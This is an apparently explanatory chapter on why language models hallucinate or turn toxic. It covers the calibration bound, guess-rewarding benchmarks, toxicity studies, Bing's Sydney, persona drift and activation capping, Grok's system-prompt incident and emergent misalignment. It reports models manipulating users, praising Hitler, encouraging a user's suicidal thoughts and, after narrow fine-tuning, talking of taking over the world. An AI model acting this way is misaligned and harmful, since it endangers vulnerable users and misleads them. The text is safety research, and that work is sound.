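For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false. Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Since $\delta$ is zero here, the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is almost equal to the actual error rate of 364/365.

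### Why calibration forces errors

Let *T* be the set of texts above the threshold and *p* the distribution of the training text. Then

$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

A small $\delta$ means that the model puts about as much total probability on those texts as the training text does. Pretraining pushes it towards zero. To see why, multiply the model's probability for every text in *T* by a number *s* and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. The average training penalty changes by

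$$-\,p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

and the slope of this at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$. Unless the slope is zero, a small change in *s* would lower the penalty, so the training procedure still has something to gain.

This is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning meets a similar standard while knowing nothing about tomorrow. But it does rule out the cheap way of never being wrong. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and it puts all its probability on a phrase that makes up only a small part of the training text, so its $\delta$ is large. (A perfect copy of the training distribution would be both calibrated and free of errors, but learning one would take a prohibitive amount of data.)

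The proof doesn't involve tokens, so the bound applies to any system that learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, unlike LeCun's argument, which blames writing answers one token at a time. The bound does assume unmodified sampling. Greedy decoding can do better when the right answer is the most probable, for example at 0.4 with every alternative lower. It doesn't help with a birthday the model has never seen, because no date stands out as the most probable.

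### Three sources of error

If a base model's errors come from difficulty telling valid texts from invalid ones, then whatever causes that difficulty will also make the model write falsehoods. Of these causes, Kalai and colleagues focus on arbitrary facts, poor models and false training text.

An **arbitrary fact** is one that no pattern predicts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program can learn to label photos of pets as cats or dogs, but no program could learn to label them with the pets' birthdays. Spelling follows patterns, so large models hardly ever misspell a word even though they invent dates.

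How often a base model errs on such facts depends on how many the training data left out. Nobody can count what is missing, but Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this sort, which is the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If many of the birds in a survey turned up a single time, there are probably many species that the survey missed. The language-model version is the singleton rate. Among *N* training examples, count the questions that appear with an answer exactly once, and divide by *N*:

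$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{questions answered exactly once}}{N}$$

Then, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" covers the subtracted terms. For a calibrated model with 100 million training examples they come to two percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18%, but with one million examples the floor is only about 8%.

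The facts that appear once matter as a gauge of the facts the model never saw. The model may well memorise those that appear once, so they need not be the ones it gets wrong. The bound is close to the best possible in this setting, since some calibrated learning method achieves nearly the same error rate. Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to avoid the bound, because the theorem already allows for them.

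The capitals of countries are at the other extreme because they appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is near zero, so the bound doesn't imply that models will get them wrong, and models rarely do. Canberra is a convenient example but isn't typical in this respect. A published book or article usually has several mentions online, so the singleton rate for references should also be low, but models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues concede that the singleton rate doesn't explain this and suggest that the second source of error might.

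One source of errors is a **poor model**, one that can't represent the pattern or hasn't learnt it well. An old example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it must give the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A modern example is counting the letters in a word that the model receives as a few tokens.

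The third source is **false training text**. If people repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, a model that predicts text well will rank the misconception first. The wrong answer can then have probability 0.5 and the right one 0.3, in which case greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so we should expect more errors with real data than the bound gives. Post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

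(The list could be longer. A model asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message will fail because the computation is out of reach, and a question unlike anything in the training text can mislead it too.)

This line of work's definition of a falsehood is open to question. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, from which the present theory grew. That framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The present theory avoids part of this problem, but only by assuming that all training text is valid.

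Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Grading that pays for guesses

All of this concerns base models. Post-training can break calibration, and often does, so it could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and his co-authors argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers grade them.

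Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks use this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help with the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors, so a confident made-up answer may score higher than abstaining there too.

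Two of OpenAI's own models show what this does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many false statements. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to guess. When both models were instructed to make their best guess at every question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

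The proposed repair is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold *t* and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c - t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% likely to be right would gain 0.6. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9, and a threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

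The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. A model has what the preprint calls behavioral calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and says "I don't know" when it is below. The preprint mistakenly reverses the inequality, which would make the model abstain on the questions it is surest of. The *Nature* version states the rule correctly.

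To see whether this would change what developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four then-recent models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The columns show scores on the same questions, first with no penalty for errors and then with 1 point off for each. The prompt mentioned neither scoring rule.

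| Model | No penalty: before | No penalty: with the check | Penalty of 1: before | Penalty of 1: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who measured only accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, even though it would be worth keeping under a score that penalizes errors. Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't adjust nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

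With the rules stated, the remedy also did better when errors carried no penalty, but that result is weaker evidence than it seems. Abstaining can't help under that rule, so the researchers changed the remedy to have the model pick the better of its two answers.

The arithmetic of grading is hard to dispute, but it's less clear how much of today's guessing it explains. The argument assumes that developers choose data and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores. That is plausible, but the experiment only shows what such a developer would choose and isn't evidence that developers choose this way. The *Nature* paper itself also raises a practical objection. People seldom attach a confidence threshold to a question, so a model that abstains well when the prompt states the stakes may still have to work out how bad a mistake would be.

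### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models will inevitably state some falsehoods. They used computability theory to argue that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model that people use as a general problem solver must get something wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, specifically calibrated ones. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, as the theorem requires.

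The two positions are more compatible than they sound. A system that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but it can avoid errors if it is allowed to decline. The harder question is what a system loses by declining, and the database doesn't help answer it because it can do almost nothing. Other theoretical work that the preprint cites, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

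To decline questions at the right times, a model also needs some estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this can be easier for a small model than for a large one. For example, a small model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, while a larger model that can answer some has to estimate its confidence each time.

Tests with made-up subjects give partial support. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 57 models to classify microbes with invented species names, allowing "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the replies still assigned the nonexistent microbe to a group, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. The best was GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, ahead of the full GPT-5. The worst,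 Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, was also small, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The wide range suggests that models don't all invent answers at the same fixed rate. However, invented species are an easy case for abstention, because "NA" is always the correct answer.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark meant to separate ignorance from guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs it. The benchmark tests what a model can recall without a search engine or supplied documents. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

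Its best-known figure is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item, wrongly describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The item gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

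Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at maximum effort (the setting for how much a model reasons before answering). Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, and wrong answers made up about 57% of those, which is its hallucination rate.

For the other leading models, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has results from October and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) from November. Together with the benchmark's own page, they give this picture:

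| Model and effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy, so it must have missed more than 21% of the questions and given false answers to at least 12% of all questions. The Gemini models, with a rate of 4%, must have given false answers to at most 4% of all questions, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, which fits the point about Māori.

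Rates have come down a long way for some developers. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that change must be extra abstention, because a model that merely knew more would not have moved the rate so far. (The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't evidence of a relapse. The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.)

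Grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' headline index now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Developers watch this index, and it now provides the kind of incentive that Kalai and his co-authors asked for.

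However, because the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model doesn't get right, a model near the top can lower its index score by learning more. For example, a model with Fable's results on 100 questions would have 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 others. If it learns the answer to one question on which it used to abstain, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20. By the published weights, the higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14, for a net loss of 0.04 points.

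## Why an assistant turns toxic, hostile or strange

A base model learns abuse the same way it learns facts, from text that people wrote. The pretraining penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the text, so a model that gave a hostile sentence zero probability would incur an infinite penalty if that sentence appeared in the training data. The average penalty is lowest when the probability of hostile text in a given context roughly matches how often it follows that context in the training data. Post-training lowers that probability for an assistant's replies but can't reduce it to zero, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

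How often the remainder shows depends on how many replies the model writes and on what is already in the conversation.

### Toxic degeneration

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured toxicity in training text and in model output. They used Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. About 4.3% of the 8 million web documents used to train GPT-2, or some 340,000, scored 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums.

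They then had five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each write 10,000 short passages with no prompt, and looked at the worst passage in samples of different sizes. For every model, the worst of 100 passages scored above 0.5 on average. For most of them, the worst of 1,000 scored above 0.9.

For the main experiment they cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had each model continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. When the opening was innocuous, GPT-3 still wrote at least one toxic continuation in 50% of cases. When the opening was itself toxic, the figure was 87%. If every innocuous opening carried the same risk, a risk of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce that 50%:

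$$1 - (1 - 0.027)^{25} \approx 0.5$$

The true average must be higher, because some openings are riskier than others and a second toxic continuation of the same opening adds nothing to the count.

The toxic text did not come from the unreliable tail of unlikely tokens, because Gehman and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which removes the least likely tokens. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs only reduced the share of innocuous openings after which GPT-2 wrote something toxic from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered it to 23%.

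The classifier's scores matched human judgments less well on GPT-2's text than on web text (a correlation of 0.65 against 0.83), and classifiers of this kind overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. The worst of 1,000 scores will sometimes be the classifier's worst mistake, so part of the growth with sample size may be measurement error. The models tested were also older base models, and preference training has since made assistants much less prone to toxic output. The number of draws still matters, though, because assistants now write vastly more text.

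### Rare replies at scale

Suppose an assistant gives an abusive reply in one conversation out of 100,000. With *p* for that probability and *n* for the number of conversations,

$$\text{expected number} = np, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an assistant gives an abusive reply in one of every 100,000 conversations, a million conversations should contain ten such replies, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000. But a developer who tests the assistant on 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no abusive replies, and would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding none in 1,000 conversations only makes rates above about 0.3% implausible, and at 0.3% a million conversations would contain 3,000 abusive replies.

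When a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, a sample of *n* replies almost always contains no examples of it, so the estimated probability is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Researchers have looked for ways to sample the rare replies directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares these methods on simple behaviours, such as profanity or switching language, and finds none that is both efficient and faithful to what the model would write.

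Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by estimating each query's probability of getting a bad reply, instead of marking it pass or fail. A query that got a good reply may still have had a 1% chance of a bad one. They estimate this probability from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies, and then study the riskiest queries.

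Let $p_n$ be the level of risk that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they found that it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad reply and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\log p_n$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and it should fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. That gives about a 5% chance for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a higher risk than any query in the test would have shown.

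Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models of the time. In a test of requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. In a test closer to ordinary use, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them would make the model to pick, for example, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was five percentage points.

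A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The method also assumes that queries after release resemble those before it, which fails when users adapt to the model or find new uses for it. Still, a rough forecast is more useful than a plain count, which would give zero.

Because risk can differ between queries, an abuse rate of "one in 100,000" can describe two different situations. Every conversation might carry the same tiny risk, in which case a second try after an abusive reply will almost certainly be fine. Or one conversation in 100,000 might reach a point where abuse is the model's most probable reply. A second try would then probably produce abuse again, and greedy decoding would produce it every time.

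### Long conversations and Bing's "Sydney"

A conversation can reach such a point because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose a hostile reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a normal conversation but 1 in 5 right after another hostile reply. If the replies were independent, three hostile replies in a row would have a probability of one in a billion. With the dependence, it is 1 in 25,000. (The numbers are made up, but any strong dependence has this effect.)

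The best-known case is from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of testers. People soon called it Sydney, after its internal code name. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chatbot claimed to a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and wrote, "You're married, but you love me".

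Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from the first week of the test, attributes the problem to chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model at times reflects the tone of the person writing to it. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

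Both reasons concern the text already in the conversation, not an unlucky draw, and Microsoft's remedy was to shorten that text. According to the programmer Simon Willison, around February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five messages and added filters that ended a chat when the user asked about the chatbot's opinions or feelings. By Microsoft's account, it soon raised the limit to six turns. The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft published no measurements with it. Because the filters and the limit were introduced together, outsiders couldn't tell how much the shorter chats helped.

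### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper, measured this kind of change inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The measurements used activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its logits.

They gave each model instructions to play 275 characters, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. A second model judged whether the character came through. For the replies that passed, they averaged the activations, which gave one list of numbers per character. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's average and the average over the characters:

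$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

The position of a reply with activations *h* is its projection on this axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$. Replies in the role of a consultant or reviewer are towards the assistant's end, and those in the role of a ghost or hermit are towards the other.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same axis when they looked for the direction along which the characters differed most, without singling out the assistant, so the axis isn't only a product of its definition. The characters lined up along it in much the same way in all three models. The base version of Gemma had almost the same structure, so post-training seems to have selected a region that pretraining had already formed rather than built a new character from nothing.

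A test of what moves a model along the axis used 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. All three models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature caused the most drift, while practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the model in its normal range.

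Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, not on where the model was before. The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A strange reply may therefore lead to more strangeness largely because the user answers it in kind. The finding also suggests that drift is reversible. In one conversation that began far from the assistant end of the axis, Qwen complied with earlier harmful requests, but ordinary how-to questions brought it back into its normal range, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the samples.

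Drift isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers. Across all characters, the position of one reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next reply (0.39 to 0.52), and replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. In one simulated conversation, a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness mentioned a worried family, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality". In another, Llama ended by encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

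To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor $\tau$ under the model's position and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If *v* is scaled to length one and the floor is 10, a position of 12 doesn't change. A position of 7 gives a minimum of −3, so the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 10. This is called activation capping. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it is applied at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

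On 1,100 adversarial prompts, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, these prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter must still have worked with it. The researchers also chose the floor and the layers by their results on these same tests, which tends to make results look better than they are.

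The 60% figure also applies to deliberate attacks, not natural drift. The evidence on drift comes from a handful of conversations replayed with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusions, and Llama's identified the signs of distress. The users were simulated and none of the models was a frontier or reasoning model, so the method has not been shown to work as well in the assistants most people use.

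### Instructions that bring it out: Grok

Sometimes the cause is text that the user never sees. Most assistants receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A bad line in it changes the output probabilities for every user.

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late the night before had brought some old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran tests with parts of the instructions removed and traced the behaviour to three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it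 was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced whatever hate speech was already in a thread. Microsoft had described the same mirroring in Bing as an accident of long chats, whereas Grok had been instructed to do it.

The historian Angus Johnston, one of the critics cited by the news site Mezha, called this account disingenuous because Grok had started some of the offensive exchanges itself. Engadget also reports that some of the posts were unprompted. Mirroring can't explain those, though the line about giving offence might. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend to encourage "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok's training probably contributed as well.

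It was the second such episode in three months. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the system prompt.

The trouble in July began soon after a change that engineers could date and undo, as did the gibberish that serving faults caused in ChatGPT. A constant one-in-100,000 risk would not have produced such a sudden cluster. But a system prompt only shifts probabilities, so the model must already have been able to produce the hateful text.

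### Narrow training, broad hostility

Further training can do the same thing more durably. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

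Hostile answers appeared in only some samples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the original rates as 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. At 6%, someone who gets a civil answer to one question has learnt very little about the model. Ten independent answers would include at least one hostile answer about 46% of the time.

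Secure code had no such effect, so the content of the examples mattered, not just the fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model's activations before and after such training and found that one pattern had grown stronger in every misaligned model they examined. They called it the "toxic persona" because, in pretraining text, it is most active in the speech of morally questionable characters. Weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, and strengthening it made the original model behave worse, so it helps cause the misalignment.

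They trace the effect to pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of fiction and forum talk can already continue text in the voice of a malicious character. Such a character would give bad car advice, so training can easily make that advice more probable by strengthening the character. But the character also has views on banks and human beings, and those become more probable too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same fields. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories of villains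 and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model hostile, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. The form or phrasing of the training examples therefore matters as well as their content.

It is less clear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Vetter and colleagues' models had at most 27 billion. The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Vetter and colleagues trained mostly on advice and used the eight hand-picked questions. Both groups used 5,400 training examples, but Vetter and colleagues updated the weights after every 16 examples (about 340 updates) and Schreiber and Goldstein after every 128 (about 43). The number of questions can't be the full explanation,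 because *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 and still found rates of 27% to 35% after medical, financial and sports fine-tuning.

Developers may also be able to avoid or reverse the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learnt the narrow task before it turned hostile. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues are more doubtful about quick repairs in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). In their own experiments, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

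Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judging model and the cut-off scores, and that they can confuse hostility with a loss of ability. That confusion is a real risk in Vetter and colleagues' data, where up to 18% of the misaligned models' answers were incoherent. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, in eight models and with 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways.

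## Finding out which failure you have

"The capital of Australia is Sydney" could result from an unlucky draw from good probabilities, a misconception that the model ranks first, or a serving fault that removed "Canberra" from the possible outputs. The sentence looks the same in all three cases, but each cause produces different results when a tester runs the prompt again.

### Rerunning the prompt

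The rerun has to use the exact prompt, including the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the software added. Retyping the question in a new chat window tests a different prompt. The model version and decoding settings also have to match.

Twenty repetitions are enough for a first look. An error with a probability of 95% will turn up about 19 times, and one with a probability of 50% will nearly always turn up between 6 and 14 times. An error with a probability of 5% will turn up once on average, but there is a 36% chance it won't turn up at all.

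The tester then runs the prompt once with greedy decoding. If the error was rare among the samples and the greedy reply is right, the random draw caused the error. If the greedy reply and nearly every sample contain the same error, the cause is the model's probabilities. Errors that vary between samples, such as a different birthday each time, suggest that the model has no answer, in which case the greedy reply is just another guess.

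Greedy replies can also vary slightly between runs, so variation alone isn't evidence of a fault. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero to write about Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server handles many people's requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

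Many services also report the probability of each chosen token and of a few alternatives. The relevant probabilities are those at the first wrong token, which may come well before the false statement because an early choice can affect the rest of the answer. If that token had a probability of 2% and a good alternative had 90%, the error came from an unlucky draw.

These probabilities must come from the same settings as the samples. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports one case in which a tiny Qwen model chose option D with a token entropy of zero, meaning near-certainty, yet five resamples gave D, A, B, D and C. The paper concludes that the model's confidence in its token did not extend to its answer. But if the answer is a single token, sampling from those probabilities would give D almost every time, so the resamples presumably came from different settings.

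A serving fault can look like either bad luck or a settled error. The routing bug at Anthropic in 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, which would look like bad luck to anyone who hit it once. In its worst hour it affected 16%. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably reach the same kind of server on the next try and get poor replies again. The tester should therefore send the prompt by another route, such as a different server, an older software build or another company that hosts the same model. For example, the bug that put Thai characters into English replies did not affect third-party platforms.

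If the prompt included documents, the tester should compare the claim with them. The claim may contradict them or be missing from them, or the model may have copied it from a document that is wrong. If the prompt had no documents, the tester can test for missing knowledge by adding a passage that contains the answer, which usually fixes that failure.

But a consistently wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, tens of thousands of short factual questions. Each model answered each question once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Of the questions a model got wrong at least once, it got 88% to 93% wrong all six times, so few of these errors depended on chance in sampling, at least at that low temperature.

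They then took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and changed the text around them, which made between 4% and 14% of the answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Adjusting the model's activations towards those of correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of such errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never got right. So it is worth rewording a question a few times before concluding that the model doesn't know the answer.

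| Cause | Repeated samples | Greedy reply | First wrong token | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Error is rare | Usually right | Low probability, with a good token well above it | Error fades at a lower temperature |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong answers scatter | One of the wrong answers | Low probability, and so are its rivals | Supplying the fact cures it |
| Learned misconception | Same error recurs | Same error | High probability | Error survives new chats and rewording |
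| Drift over a long chat | Error recurs with the full conversation | Usually the same error | High probability after that conversation | Error disappears in a new chat |
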